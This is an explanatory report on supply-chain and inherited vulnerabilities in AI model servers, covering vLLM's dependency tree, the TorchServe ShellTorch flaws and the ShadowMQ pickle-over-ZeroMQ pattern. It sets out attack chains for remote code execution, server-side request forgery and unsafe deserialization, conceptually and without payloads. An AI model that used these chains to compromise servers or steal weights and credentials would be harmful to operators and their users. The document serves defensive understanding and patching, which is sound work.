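# Supply-chain attacks on AI model-serving frameworks and their dependencies

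## What a model server is and what software it depends on

A model server is software that loads a trained AI model and uses it to answer requests sent over a network. Engineers also call it a serving framework or an inference engine. When someone asks a chatbot a question, or a company's program sends a contract to be summarized, a model server receives the text, runs the model on it and returns the result. Well-known open-source examples are TorchServe, NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, SGLang and vLLM.

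The developers of a model server write only part of the code that runs on the machine. The rest comes from dependencies, the outside software packages that a program needs in order to run. The server's supply chain includes these packages, compiled libraries, system images and model files, as well as the people and machines that publish them. A supply-chain attack reaches the server through one of these outside parts.

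### The path of one request

vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, and now has more than 2,000 contributors. Its developers describe its inner workings in vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, which divides the running server into several processes, each a separate program with its own memory.

A request first reaches the API server process, which listens for web traffic. This process splits the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments the model operates on, and loads any attached images. It then passes the request to the engine core process through ZMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. According to vLLM's blog, a scheduler inside the engine core selects the requests for the next step of computation. The engine core also manages the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the server from recomputing the whole conversation for every new token.

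The selected batch then goes to the GPU workers, the processes that each control one GPU. Each worker loaded the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) when the server started, and now runs the batch through them. Each pass usually yields one more token per request, and the engine core schedules more passes until the answer is complete. The API server turns the tokens into text and streams it to the user while the GPUs generate the rest.

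With four GPUs sharing one copy of the model, vLLM runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers. With eight GPUs and four copies of the model, it runs 17, and every API server has a connection to every engine core. The largest models do not fit on one ordinary machine, so messages inside the server have to cross a network. In an example from vLLM's documentation, the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 GB and are split across 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with roughly 50 GB on each.

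Who can send messages to a process depends partly on the address it binds to, which is where it accepts connections. A program that binds to 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from its own machine. A program that binds to 0.0.0.0 accepts them through every network interface the machine has, so anyone the firewall lets through can connect. The setting is easy to get wrong in a container, an isolated bundle of a program and its files, because 127.0.0.1 there means the container itself. Model servers in containers therefore commonly bind to 0.0.0.0 and rely on settings outside the container to block unwanted connections.

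### Why attackers want the machine, and how they use it

The workers must hold a model's weights in usable form, and an attacker who copies a private model's weights can gain the result of all the money spent on training it. Users' prompts pass through the API server as readable text, and people put contracts, medical questions and unpublished source code into them. Attackers can also steal GPU time to mine cryptocurrency or to resell.

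Credentials may matter more than any of this, because they give access to other machines. A server that downloads its model from cloud storage needs a key to that storage, and the same machine often holds other keys. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, cite a malicious release of the LiteLLM software that collected cloud credentials, SSH keys (for logging in to other computers) and secrets from Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage containers.

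The most direct way to all of it is remote code execution, in which an attacker elsewhere on the network makes the server run code the attacker has chosen. A simple example is an online calculator that has Python evaluate whatever a visitor types. Most visitors type something like "2 + 3", but if one types an instruction to show the current date, the calculator shows the date, even though nobody meant it to offer that function. It would also run a harmful instruction, with all the permissions of the calculator program.

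Server-side request forgery gives an attacker less, only the ability to make the server fetch an address the attacker chose. For example, a server for a model that handles images may accept a link to a picture and download it. An outsider who cannot reach the status page of an office printer can submit a link to that page, and the server can fetch it because the server is inside the company network. The risk is greater on cloud machines, because many of them can reach an internal address that supplies temporary credentials to the software running there.

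Deserialization recurs throughout the history of model servers. A program turns an object into bytes to save it in a file or send it to another process, and deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. In a format like JSON, the bytes can describe only plain data, such as text, numbers and lists. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, instead stores a series of instructions for building the object, and one permitted instruction is to call a Python function with stored arguments. For example, pickle restores a calendar date by calling the date function with the stored value. The format doesn't limit which function a file can name. A file could name the print function and the word "hello", and "hello" would appear on the screen during loading, before the program could inspect what it had loaded. If the file names a more powerful function, loading it amounts to remote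 code execution. Engineers call this unsafe deserialization. A model server is exposed to it wherever its processes exchange pickled messages and wherever it loads a model saved as a pickle, which was for years the usual way to save a PyTorch model.

### What one installation of vLLM brings with it

Most Python software comes from PyPI, a public index where anyone can upload a package. An engineer can install vLLM with one command. The installer fetches vLLM from PyPI, reads the list of packages vLLM depends on, chooses a version of each, and does the same for the packages those depend on.

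vLLM 0.21.0, released on May 15, 2026, lists 69 direct dependencies (vLLM, 2026). PyTorch does the mathematics, FastAPI provides the web interface, pyzmq carries the messages between processes, and Pillow and OpenCV handle images. The list also gives the acceptable versions of each package, with much tighter limits for some than for others.

| Versions that vLLM 0.21.0 accepts | Number of packages | Examples |
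|---|---|---|
| One exact version | 16 | torch, numba, flashinfer-python |
| A range with a minimum and a maximum | 5 | setuptools, xgrammar |
| Any version above a minimum, sometimes with exclusions | 26 | transformers, protobuf, aiohttp |
| Any version | 22 | numpy, pillow, pyyaml |

Pinning a dependency means fixing its exact version or the hash of its contents. vLLM pins 16 packages by version. It sets no upper version limit for 48 of the 69, so a fresh installation normally takes the newest release of each that the other packages' limits allow. The same installation command can therefore install different versions when run a week later.

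Each package on vLLM's list has dependencies of its own, which are called transitive dependencies. For example, aiohttp, which handles web connections, requires seven more packages, including yarl, multidict and attrs. Few people who install vLLM will have heard of them. The *vllm-openai* container image from Chainguard, a company that sells hardened versions of open-source software, contains 617 packages. That is about nine times the length of vLLM's own list, but the count includes system software, such as the bash command shell and the aom video codec. The official vLLM image will differ.

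Cesarano and Monperrus measured the same growth across 48 open-source projects that together cover data collection, training and serving. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. Transitive dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. These figures exclude the GPU driver and the Linux kernel that the software runs on, because a package manager does not record them.

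Much of the code is written in languages other than Python. According to vLLM's *GPU* installation guide, the package contains precompiled binaries in C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The Linux file for version 0.33.0 is 336 MB, and the instructions for that version include a second command that downloads more precompiled GPU routines for a faster start. Compiled code is harder to review than Python source, and its parts have to be closely compatible. The commit message *Downgrade default CUDA version to 12.8 for PyTorch cu128 compatibility* describes one mismatch. PyTorch's packages on PyPI used CUDA 12.8 and required the matching version of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. A vLLM package built for CUDA 12.9 conflicted with that library at run time, so vLLM's developers moved their default build back to 12.8. The cuBLAS package is not among the 69 direct dependencies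 of vLLM 0.21.0.

An operator who needs a security fix in PyTorch may have to wait for a new vLLM release or recompile vLLM. In the vLLM forum thread *Hard dependency on Torch 2.9.0?*, a user asked whether one could change the required PyTorch version from 2.9.0 to 2.9.1 by editing a line. The answer was that this might not work, because vLLM's compiled routines depend on specific PyTorch versions.

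Many operators download a ready-made container image instead of doing the Python installation themselves. The image usually adds the server and its packages to a base image, a minimal operating system that somebody else maintains. Rancher's *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3*, which packages vLLM for customers of the Linux company SUSE, is 5.7 GB and is built on a SUSE base image. Images can be built on other images in several layers, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the resulting dependencies may have no single manifest listing them all.

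Plugins add code that the server loads while it runs. vLLM has plugins for hardware from Google, Intel, Huawei and others. The plugin for Apple computers, vLLM-Metal, is a community project. vLLM's documentation directs vLLM-Metal users to models that another community group has converted and published on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, so the server, the plugin and the model come from three different groups.

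The model is loaded last and is usually larger than all the software installed before it. It consists of weights, a tokenizer and configuration files, and sometimes Python code. vLLM supports more than 200 model architectures from Hugging Face. An operator who reviews every Python package is still exposed to a major route of attack if they load a pickle file from an untrusted source, because the file can run arbitrary code when loaded.

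### Where a model gateway sits

A company rarely uses a single model. It may run two open models on its own vLLM servers and buy access to others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model gateway such as LiteLLM gives all the company's programs one address to call. The gateway checks whether the caller has permission, selects a server or provider, forwards the request and records the cost. It doesn't need a GPU because it doesn't load model weights.

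The gateway belongs to the same supply chain for practical reasons. Every prompt passes through it before reaching a model server, so whoever controls it can read the prompts and alter the answers without compromising the server. Unlike a single vLLM server, it holds the API keys for all the providers. Engineers also install it the way they install vLLM, from PyPI or as a container image, and it has many dependencies.

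### Inherited flaws and planted code

An attacker can exploit this chain through inherited flaws or planted code. An inherited flaw is a mistake in a dependency, or in code that developers copied from another project, that makes the program using it vulnerable. Planted code is malicious code that an attacker adds to a dependency so that users install it themselves.

Inherited flaws are usually public by the time most operators hear of them. A known flaw receives a CVE number, a shared identifier whose record links to details. For example, the entry for one timing flaw in vLLM in GCVE, a public database, lists the type of weakness, the developers' advisory and the change that fixed it. A CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10, where 7.0 and above is high and 9.0 and above is critical.

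Such flaws have accumulated in Rancher's image, which contains vLLM 0.13.0 from December 2025. The security scan on the image's page lists high-severity flaws in protobuf (a data format library), python-multipart (which reads uploaded forms) and the cryptography package, all with fixed versions available. The protobuf fixes are in versions 5.29.6 and 6.33.5. vLLM 0.21.0, available by May 2026, requires at least protobuf 5.29.6 and excludes all versions from 6.30 through 6.33.4, but operators who stayed on the old image did not get this protection.

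A scan can list many more flaws than an attacker could use to break in. Chainguard's *lmcache-vllm-openai*, an image that combines vLLM with a caching add-on, has open entries for the C library glibc, the SQLite database and the Perl language. One glibc flaw takes up five lines because the library is split into five packages. Scanners generally match version numbers, so they can list a flaw in Perl even if the server never runs Perl, in which case the flaw is of little use to an attacker. Many known flaws also don't allow an attacker to take over the server. The most common type in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) is denial of service, which makes a program crash or stall.

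Planted code looks like an ordinary update and has no CVE number when it arrives. PyPI distributes packages but does not audit them, according to the notice on vLLM's page there. An attacker might upload a package with a name close to a popular one, or take over a maintainer's account. A more ambitious attacker might target the release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes a project's software. In a small project, a maintainer might mark the code as version 1.2, after which a rented machine fetches it, runs the tests, builds the package and uploads it to PyPI with a stored access token. Anyone who steals the token can publish under the project's name. Control of the rented machine lets an attacker add code that never appears in the public source, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that the resulting package can still carry a valid signature.

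Updating quickly is the remedy for an inherited flaw, but it exposes operators to planted code, because those who update first are the first victims of a malicious release. vLLM sets no upper version limit on 48 of its dependencies, so a fresh installation automatically picks up their security fixes and would pick up a malicious release in the same way. vLLM itself published 15 releases between January 1 and May 15, 2026, about one every nine days, and each upgrade could bring in security fixes, malicious code or both.

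### When the flaw is in the server itself

Some attacks on model servers exploit flaws in the server's own code and are not supply-chain attacks. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that sent large numbers of overlapping requests to vLLM and SGLang and found 15 potential vulnerabilities, ten of which the servers' developers have confirmed. In the most serious group, one user's request reused cached data from another user's, so text from the first conversation could appear in the second. The attacker in the study is an ordinary customer who sends valid requests, and the bugs do not involve any outside package.

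*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes attackers by what they can do. A prompt user can send text and read the output, while a supply-chain adversary can tamper with model files, tokenizers, packages or plug-ins. By that test, planting code is plainly a supply-chain attack, but someone who exploits an inherited flaw may need only a network connection and may not have tampered with anything. Inherited flaws are still connected to the supply chain because a mistake in another project makes the operator vulnerable. The operator also usually depends on that project for the fix.

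A flaw in a model server becomes a supply-chain problem once other people build on the server. The one critical entry visible in the scan of Rancher's image is a flaw in vLLM itself, fixed in version 0.14.1. Everyone who ran the image inherited the flaw and needed a new image from SUSE as well as the fix from vLLM. Developers who copy code from one server into another also copy its flaws, and no dependency list shows the connection. An attacker who breaks into a machine that holds a project's token for publishing packages can also use the token to send malicious releases to that project's users.

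## TorchServe: an open management port, unchecked downloads and an unsafe YAML parser

In July 2023 Oligo Security, a company that sells attack-detection software, reported a group of flaws in TorchServe, the model server that Amazon and Meta maintained for PyTorch models. The flaws, which Oligo named ShellTorch, let anyone who could reach a server's management port run code on the machine without a password. One came from SnakeYAML, a Java library for reading settings files. The others originated in TorchServe and affected many people because Amazon, Google and several open-source projects had built TorchServe into their products.

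### Interfaces, archives and handlers

TorchServe's front end, written in Java, receives requests and passes them to worker processes that run the models. It listens on three ports, which are numbered connection points on one machine. Port 8080 is for inference, so a program might send it a photo and get back the label "tabby cat". Port 8082 supplies system metrics. Port 8081 is for management. An operator can use it to add or remove models or change the number of workers while the server keeps running, and in 2023 none of this required a login.

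TorchServe loads models from model archives, compressed files with the extension .mar. Each archive contains the model and a handler, a Python file that defines how to process each request. The handler for an image classifier might load the model at startup, resize each incoming photo, run the model on it and convert the resulting number into a word. Because these steps differ slightly from model to model, TorchServe lets the person who packages the model write them in Python, and it runs whatever the file contains.

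A second kind of archive, with the extension .war, holds a workflow that joins several models. For example, one model might find the dogs in a photo and pass each one to a second model that identifies the breed. The archive includes a specification in YAML, a text format for settings, that lists the models and the order data moves between them.

### A management port open to the network

Oligo's researchers installed TorchServe by following the official guide, using the default configuration and one of the project's sample models. All three ports accepted connections from the network because the default address was 0.0.0.0. The documentation wrongly described the management port as reachable only from the machine itself. A startup script for the container image also printed a hard-coded address, 127.0.0.1, regardless of the address the server was using.

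The open management port gave strangers the same powers as an operator, but it never received a CVE number. The fix was to bind the port to 127.0.0.1 by changing one line in the configuration file.

When TorchServe runs in a container, the operator instead has to restrict how the container's ports map to the host's. TorchServe's developers changed their Docker examples to do this in the autumn of 2023. The image still exposes its ports to the host, and PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe tells operators to map them to localhost or one specific address when they start the container.

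### Model downloads from any address

An operator can register an archive from the model store, the folder where TorchServe keeps its models, or give a web address for the server to download one from. Downloading is mainly for models kept in cloud storage. The *allowed_urls* setting lists the addresses that the server may download from, so a company could limit downloads to its own storage bucket. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2023/VULN369* (2023), a bulletin from the security team of France's research network, reproduces the default value, which matched every web address and every file on the local disk. The documentation listed the setting under performance tuning, where few people would look for a security control.

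This default is a server-side request forgery vulnerability, CVE-2023-43654. In many programs, such a flaw would let an attacker do little more than view an internal web page, but TorchServe saved the download in its model store and loaded it as a model.

The maintainers responded in version 0.8.2 by adding a warning that appears when an operator leaves the default in place. The server still accepts every address unless the operator changes the setting.

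### The parser inherited from SnakeYAML

TorchServe read workflow specifications with SnakeYAML 1.31. Most YAML files contain only text, numbers and lists, but the format also allows tags, which SnakeYAML treated as the names of Java classes to instantiate. For example, a tag naming a program's Car class would make the library create a Car object. This is convenient when the program's author wrote the file, but the library's default constructor did not limit which classes a file could name, and some classes available to a Java program can load further code. Loading YAML this way has the same weakness as loading Python's pickle format, although most people think of YAML as plain text.

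SnakeYAML also offered a SafeConstructor, which builds only basic types such as numbers and text, but TorchServe's developers used the default constructor. Oligo found three functions in TorchServe that passed outside data to the default constructor, including the one that reads the specification when someone registers a workflow.

The SnakeYAML flaw's identifier, CVE-2022-1471, predates ShellTorch. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-1471* (2022) gives its publication date as December 1, 2022. TorchServe's maintainers merged their fix on August 8, 2023, one day after Oligo sent its full report and 250 days after the flaw became public. During those months, any scanner that checked TorchServe's Java libraries against known flaws could have flagged it. Such a scan would not have found the open port or the permissive download setting, because neither was a known flaw in a listed package.

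### Files that unpack outside their folder

The fourth flaw, CVE-2023-48299, is a path traversal. A compressed archive stores a path for each file, and two dots in a path mean "go up one folder". A file stored as "../notes.txt" is therefore extracted next to the intended folder instead of inside it. TorchServe unpacked archives without checking for such paths, so an attacker could use a malicious archive to put files anywhere the server process had write permission, including over a Python file that the machine would run later.

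Wiz's *CVE-2023-48299* rates the flaw 5.3, or medium severity. The score reflects only a minor effect on data integrity, not what an attacker could do with a well-placed file. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1972*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, version 0.9.0 fixed the problem by checking every path before unpacking.

### Why the download flaw was enough

In the chain that Oligo first announced, the attacker connects to the open management port and asks the server to register a workflow from an address the attacker controls. TorchServe downloads the archive because its default setting allows any address. It then parses the specification inside with SnakeYAML, which creates the objects named in the file, and these run the attacker's code. The SnakeYAML flaw is well known and has a severity score of 9.9.

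Oligo later described a shorter route without SnakeYAML. The downloaded archive contains a handler, and running the handler is what TorchServe is for. An attacker who can make the server accept an archive has no need of a bug in a parser, because the server will start the attacker's Python code as part of loading the model. PyTorch's security policy is frank about this: TorchServe executes the Python code in an archive, and running the server in a container does not guarantee isolation from an untrusted one. (Other model formats can carry code too, which is the subject of a later section.)

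Because of the shorter route, an operator who applied only the August fix, which replaced SnakeYAML, would have removed the flaw the maintainers scored highest but still had a server that ran strangers' code. Closing the management port would have blocked outside attackers from using either route. A strict list of allowed download addresses would have done the same, at least until researchers found a way around that check in 2024.

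Binding the port to localhost removes the easiest route for attackers, a direct connection from the internet. But Oligo warned that it is not a complete defence, because attackers have ways of reaching services that listen only on the local machine.

### From the first report to the public warning

Oligo's account gives the following dates, all in 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 23 | Oligo reports the flaws to the maintainers at Amazon and Meta |
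| August 7 | Oligo sends the full report |
| August 8 | The maintainers merge a fix for the SnakeYAML flaw |
| August 28 | The maintainers release version 0.8.2 |
| September 12 | Amazon updates its own container images |
| September 28 | The record for CVE-2023-43654 becomes public |
| October 2 | Meta changes the default for the management port, and Amazon warns its customers |
| October 3 | Google warns its customers, and Oligo announces ShellTorch |

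Amazon released its updated images 20 days before its warning. Customers who routinely pulled new images were safer by mid-September, but those waiting for a reason to update did not have one until October.

Oligo at first withheld the technical details at the request of Amazon and Meta. This gained less time than they had hoped, because Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attack tools owned by Rapid7, soon included a module that combined the download flaw with the SnakeYAML flaw.

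### Who else had the flaws

Oligo named seven open-source projects that used TorchServe and inherited its weaknesses. They include KServe, Kubeflow and MLflow, which companies use to deploy and manage models, and Animated Drawings, which animates children's drawings. Amazon's and Google's Deep Learning Containers, ready-made images for running models, also left the management port open by default.

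According to AWS's *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023), customers who ran the PyTorch inference images for versions 1.13.1, 2.0.0 or 2.0.1 on Amazon's general computing and container services needed TorchServe 0.8.2 if their image dated from before September 11. Customers who used the images through SageMaker, Amazon's managed machine-learning service, were not affected. Oligo Security similarly reported that additional controls reduced the exposure in Amazon's and Google's managed services, but that the same software was vulnerable when customers managed it themselves.

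Oligo also tried two ways of counting the servers that were open to the internet. The first used the distinctive error message that the management port returns when it receives an empty request. Oligo computed a hash of that message, a short fingerprint, and looked it up in Censys, a search engine that regularly scans the internet and stores the replies. The search found thousands of servers. The second used what Oligo called a simple IP scanner and found tens of thousands of addresses, including some belonging to Fortune 500 companies and national governments.

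Neither figure is exact, and each comes from a company that sells a product to address the problem. The Censys method is sound for counting TorchServe management ports that responded to outside requests. However, the error message doesn't show which version is running or whether the operator has restricted the download addresses, so an unknown share of those servers would have refused a malicious archive. I would treat "thousands of open management ports" as well supported and "tens of thousands of vulnerable servers" as an upper estimate.

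There is less evidence of actual attacks. In early October 2023 none of the three companies involved had seen signs of exploitation, according to Vumetric's *Trio of TorchServe flaws means PyTorch users need an urgent upgrade* (2023), which excerpts a report in The Register. Oligo's chief executive, Nadav Czerninski, told The Register that the attack required no technical expertise. By June 2026 OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023) listed an EPSS score of 91.7%, a statistical estimate of the probability that attackers will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. But the flaw was still not on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited.

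### Is an unsafe default a flaw?

In their advisory on CVE-2023-43654, the maintainers wrote that users may load a model from any address they like and that the user "is responsible for configuring" the list of allowed addresses. They did not consider the download setting an ordinary defect. By that reasoning, version 0.8.2 only needed to remind users of this responsibility.

The maintainers gave the flaw a severity score of 7.2, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-553* (2026) gives it 9.8 and the CVE Program's *TorchServe Server-Side Request Forgery* (2023) gives it 10, the maximum. Under all three ratings, an attacker needs only a network connection, with no account and no help from a user. The ratings differ on the damage. The maintainers' rating is based on a small loss of confidentiality and integrity and no effect on availability, which fits a server that has downloaded an unwanted file. The two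 higher ratings are based on a total loss of all three, which fits a server that has run the file.

The higher ratings are easier to defend, because a downloaded archive contains a handler that the server runs. The maintainers' own scores also seem inconsistent. They gave the SnakeYAML flaw 9.9 (OSV, *GHSA-4mqg-h5jf-j9m7*, 2023), although an attacker would reach both flaws through the same port and gain the same control of the machine.

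Operators received conflicting advice about whether the update was enough. Amazon's bulletin described both CVEs as resolved in 0.8.2. In SecurityWeek's *Critical TorchServe Flaws Could Expose AI Infrastructure of Major Companies*, a Meta spokesperson said the August patches had made the attack chain "moot". The Hacker News (2023) also listed the open management port among the problems addressed in 0.8.2, though Oligo dates that change to October 2. However, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* (2023) warned that the update did not resolve CVE-2023-43654 and that administrators had to restrict the management port and the download addresses themselves. NVD's *CVE-2023-43654 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, advises an upgrade and lists no known workarounds, although changing those two settings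 would work around the flaw.

The confusion complicated Intel's patching. In *ShellTorch Patch Availability*, Monroe asked on behalf of Intel's product security team whether another release was coming, because 0.8.2 "just does a warning" and Intel did not want to patch twice. A TorchServe developer replied that 0.8.2 had patched all the major issues and announced version 0.9.0 for mid-October. The developer thought the comment about a warning referred to missing documentation changes, which the team had since made.

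TorchServe's default configuration let people other than the operator reach the management port, and it allowed models to be loaded from any address. Each default was tolerable only if the other was strict. The maintainers have a reasonable case for allowing any address, because loading a model from a chosen address is useful, no default list could contain every company's storage, and the setting is fairly harmless when only the operator can reach the management port. But operators cannot take responsibility for a port when the manual gives them the wrong address for it. A similar argument later arose over Ray, a system for running Python programs across many machines, whose job interface also came without a login.

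### Was SnakeYAML at fault, or the programs that used it?

The dispute over SnakeYAML began months before Oligo looked at TorchServe. Lee reported the CVE on the library's issue tracker about a day after it was published, in an issue titled *CVE-2022-1471 (vulnerability in deserialization)*, and the discussion grew to 159 comments.

Andrey Somov, one of SnakeYAML's maintainers, argued that the library was working as intended. SafeConstructor had been available and documented for more than ten years, and anyone loading untrusted files could use it without upgrading. Most programs used SnakeYAML only for their own configuration files, which attackers could not supply. Somov said a stricter default would break working programs and would mainly serve to silence "low quality tooling", meaning scanners that flag a version number without checking how a program uses the library.

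The complaint about scanners was partly justified. Another participant, Rade Martinović, described a build that kept failing because of such reports, although the program read only its own configuration files. Jonathan Leitschuh, a security researcher, agreed that most tools only compare version numbers. He explained that working out whether a program uses a library safely means tracing data through the program and all its dependencies, which very few companies attempt.

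Others in the thread refuted Somov's claim that no application using SnakeYAML read untrusted data. Leitschuh listed earlier vulnerabilities with the same cause in Apache ShardingSphere, OneDev and an Oracle product, among others. Sam Gleske, a developer, reported parsing YAML from more than 10,000 untrusted users and having to go through an entire program to replace the default constructor. GreyNoise, a security company, counts at least eight vulnerabilities that the default caused before it received its own CVE.

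The maintainers first considered a list of forbidden classes. Leitschuh objected that attackers would find classes that weren't on it, and pointed to published research that already contained several. The safer design, which SnakeYAML 2.0 adopted in early 2023, is to forbid all classes except those that developers permit. According to Snyk, the default constructor in that version builds only a limited set of types, and programs that relied on the old behaviour may stop working until their developers change them.

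TorchServe is good evidence for Leitschuh's side. Its developers worked with two of the largest software companies in the world and still used the unsafe constructor in three places. They may well have thought of a workflow specification as the operator's own configuration, a use that Somov considered safe. Once the management port was open, anyone could supply the same file. A library's author cannot foresee such changes in the surrounding program, and often the program's author can't either, so the strict setting is the better default. TorchServe's developers were still at fault for leaving a publicly known flaw in place for eight months.

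The default also changed too late for some older systems. Ubuntu's security team has not fixed the SnakeYAML package in Ubuntu 24.04, a long-term support release, because it considers backporting the change infeasible. GreyNoise Labs (2024) criticized the tone of the maintainers' replies as an example of how not to handle a security report. The criticism is fair, though several people who disagreed with Somov also thanked him for maintaining, without pay, a library that their employers depended on.

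### Two more flaws in 2024

In July 2024 Amazon announced two more vulnerabilities that the security firm Kroll had reported. Both concerned the defences that operators had relied on since ShellTorch.

The first, CVE-2024-35198, let attackers bypass the list of allowed addresses. NVD's *CVE-2024-35198 Detail* explains that a web address containing ".." could get past the check, and the file would still be downloaded to the model store. A second request could then refer to the file locally, without giving an address to check. Operators who had followed the 2023 advice to write a strict list were therefore less protected than the list suggested. The fix rejects such addresses before the download begins. OSV's *CVE-2024-35198* (2024) rates the severity at 9.8.

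The second, CVE-2024-35199, repeated the original mistake on other ports. Besides its web interfaces, TorchServe accepts inference and management calls on ports 7070 and 7071 through gRPC, a protocol for communication between programs. AWS's *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024) reports that these two ports were open on all network interfaces when TorchServe ran without a container. The developers had closed the web port in October 2023 but overlooked these two. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-35199* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 8.2.

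| Flaw | Affected versions | Release with the change |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-43654, downloads from any address | 0.1.0 to 0.8.1 | 0.8.2, a warning only |
| CVE-2022-1471, unsafe YAML parsing | 0.3.0 to 0.8.1 | 0.8.2 |
| CVE-2023-48299, files unpacked outside their folder | 0.1.0 until the fix | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2024-35198, bypass of the address list | 0.3.0 to 0.10.0 | 0.11.0 |
| CVE-2024-35199, open gRPC ports | 0.3.0 to 0.10.0 | 0.11.0 |

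### Stricter defaults, then no more patches

TorchServe's developers eventually made the management functions secure by default. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe* documentation, the server now requires callers to send a secret token with each request. It also refuses to add or delete models after startup unless the operator enables this. These changes prevent a stranger who finds an open port from registering an archive, whatever the download setting. The list of allowed addresses still permits everything by default.

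These protections work only if operators leave them on. In a July 2026 copy of the project's front page, all three language-model examples include an option that turns off token authorization. The examples are meant for quick local trials, but people copy such commands into production, much as they copied the open-port setting in 2023.

The stricter defaults came near the end of the project's life. According to a notice on the same PyTorch page, TorchServe is no longer actively maintained, and no bug fixes or security patches are planned. Version 0.11.1 is the last that the security policy lists as supported. The front page still describes TorchServe as the default way to serve PyTorch models in SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI, so some people may be running it without having chosen it.

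Operators who stay on TorchServe now have to deal with any new flaw themselves, whether it is in the server or its dependencies. If another Java dependency proves vulnerable, as SnakeYAML did, no new TorchServe release will replace it, and operators will have to change and rebuild the server. Vulnerability scanners may also be slow to detect flaws. The Python community's advisory database added CVE-2023-43654 on June 29, 2026, two years and nine months after the flaw became public, so a scanner that relied only on that database would have missed it until then.

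Moving to a maintained server is the only lasting fix. Until then, operators can reduce the risk by running TorchServe 0.11.1, keeping all five ports off public networks, and leaving token authorization on and model registration off. They should also allow downloads only from their own storage and read the handler in every archive before the server loads it.

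## ShadowMQ: one unsafe pattern copied across inference engines

In November 2025, Oligo Security, which had earlier reported the TorchServe flaws, described what it called ShadowMQ, an unsafe code pattern in six AI projects run by different organizations. All six used ZeroMQ (ZMQ, the library that carries vLLM's internal messages) to pass Python objects between processes, and rebuilt those objects with pickle without checking who had sent them. Some of the projects had copied the code from one another.

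### How the parts of a split model exchange messages

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), from the group that develops SGLang, describes a server that splits a model with about a trillion parameters across eight GPUs, with 120 GB of weights on each. In tensor parallelism, a common way to split a model, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their results before moving to the next layer. All the workers must therefore process the same batch at the same time, and some process has to tell them which requests come next. Many servers send these small instructions through ZeroMQ, while large arrays usually travel directly between GPUs.

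Some servers also run the two stages of inference on separate machines, which is called disaggregation. The first stage, prefill, reads the prompt and takes a lot of computation at once. The second, decode, generates the answer by repeating a smaller computation for each token. Separating them lets an operator size each group of machines to its load, but the machines then have to coordinate the transfer of the KV cache. Several of the flaws below affect only servers that use disaggregation.

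A ZeroMQ socket is an endpoint through which a program sends or receives whole messages. In vLLM's older engine, for example, the primary machine broadcast messages from one socket, and the secondary machines subscribed to it. Unless developers turn on authentication, a listening ZeroMQ socket accepts messages from anyone who can connect to it.

### A function that receives and unpickles

ZeroMQ carries bytes, so a Python program has to convert its objects before sending them and rebuild them on arrival. In pyzmq, the Python library for ZeroMQ, the function recv_pyobj receives and rebuilds an object in one call. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* shows that the function has only two lines, one that receives a message and one that passes it to pickle.loads, which rebuilds the pickled object. A scheduler could send a dictionary meaning "run requests 14 and 15", and the worker would receive the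 same dictionary without any separate conversion code.

This is convenient between trusted processes, but unpickling can run code, so anyone who can send messages to the socket can take over the worker.

Checking an object's type after unpickling it is too late, because any code in the message has already run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes such a check in LMDeploy, another model server, which called recv_pyobj and then tested whether the result had the expected type.

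The maintainer of pyzmq told Oligo that the function was only for trusted sources and that using it on an open socket was Meta's "unsafe choice". SnakeYAML's maintainers had defended their default constructor similarly. The pyzmq project added a warning to its documentation and rewrote its examples to use signed messages about eight years after the function was added to the library.

### Which projects copied from which

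Oligo Security first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models, and then searched other model servers for it. The clearest evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also reports that Max Serve, Modular's model server, borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang.

The evidence of copying is weaker for the other projects. The Hacker News (2025) traces the root cause to Llama Stack, but Oligo's report does not identify any file that vLLM or NVIDIA took from Meta. The code also differs, since Llama Stack used recv_pyobj, whereas GitLab's *CVE-2024-11041* (2025) describes a vLLM function that called pickle.loads directly on the received data. Two teams could easily have written these independently, because pickle is the obvious way to send a Python object. Oligo found the Llama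 Stack case first, but that doesn't show that the others were copied from it. The documented copying is from vLLM to SGLang, and from both to Modular.

### What each project changed

| Project | CVE for Oligo's finding | What an attack required | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Access to a socket in Meta's own inference component | JSON instead of pickle from 0.0.41 |
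| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | The old V0 engine, with a model split across several machines | No patch for V0; the newer V1 engine is unaffected |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Local access, according to NVIDIA | Signed messages from 0.18.2 |
| Max Serve (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | An experimental caching option | msgpack instead of pickle from 25.6 |
| SGLang | None listed | Access to a ZeroMQ socket | Incomplete fixes by November 2025 |
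| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | Access to a ZeroMQ socket | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

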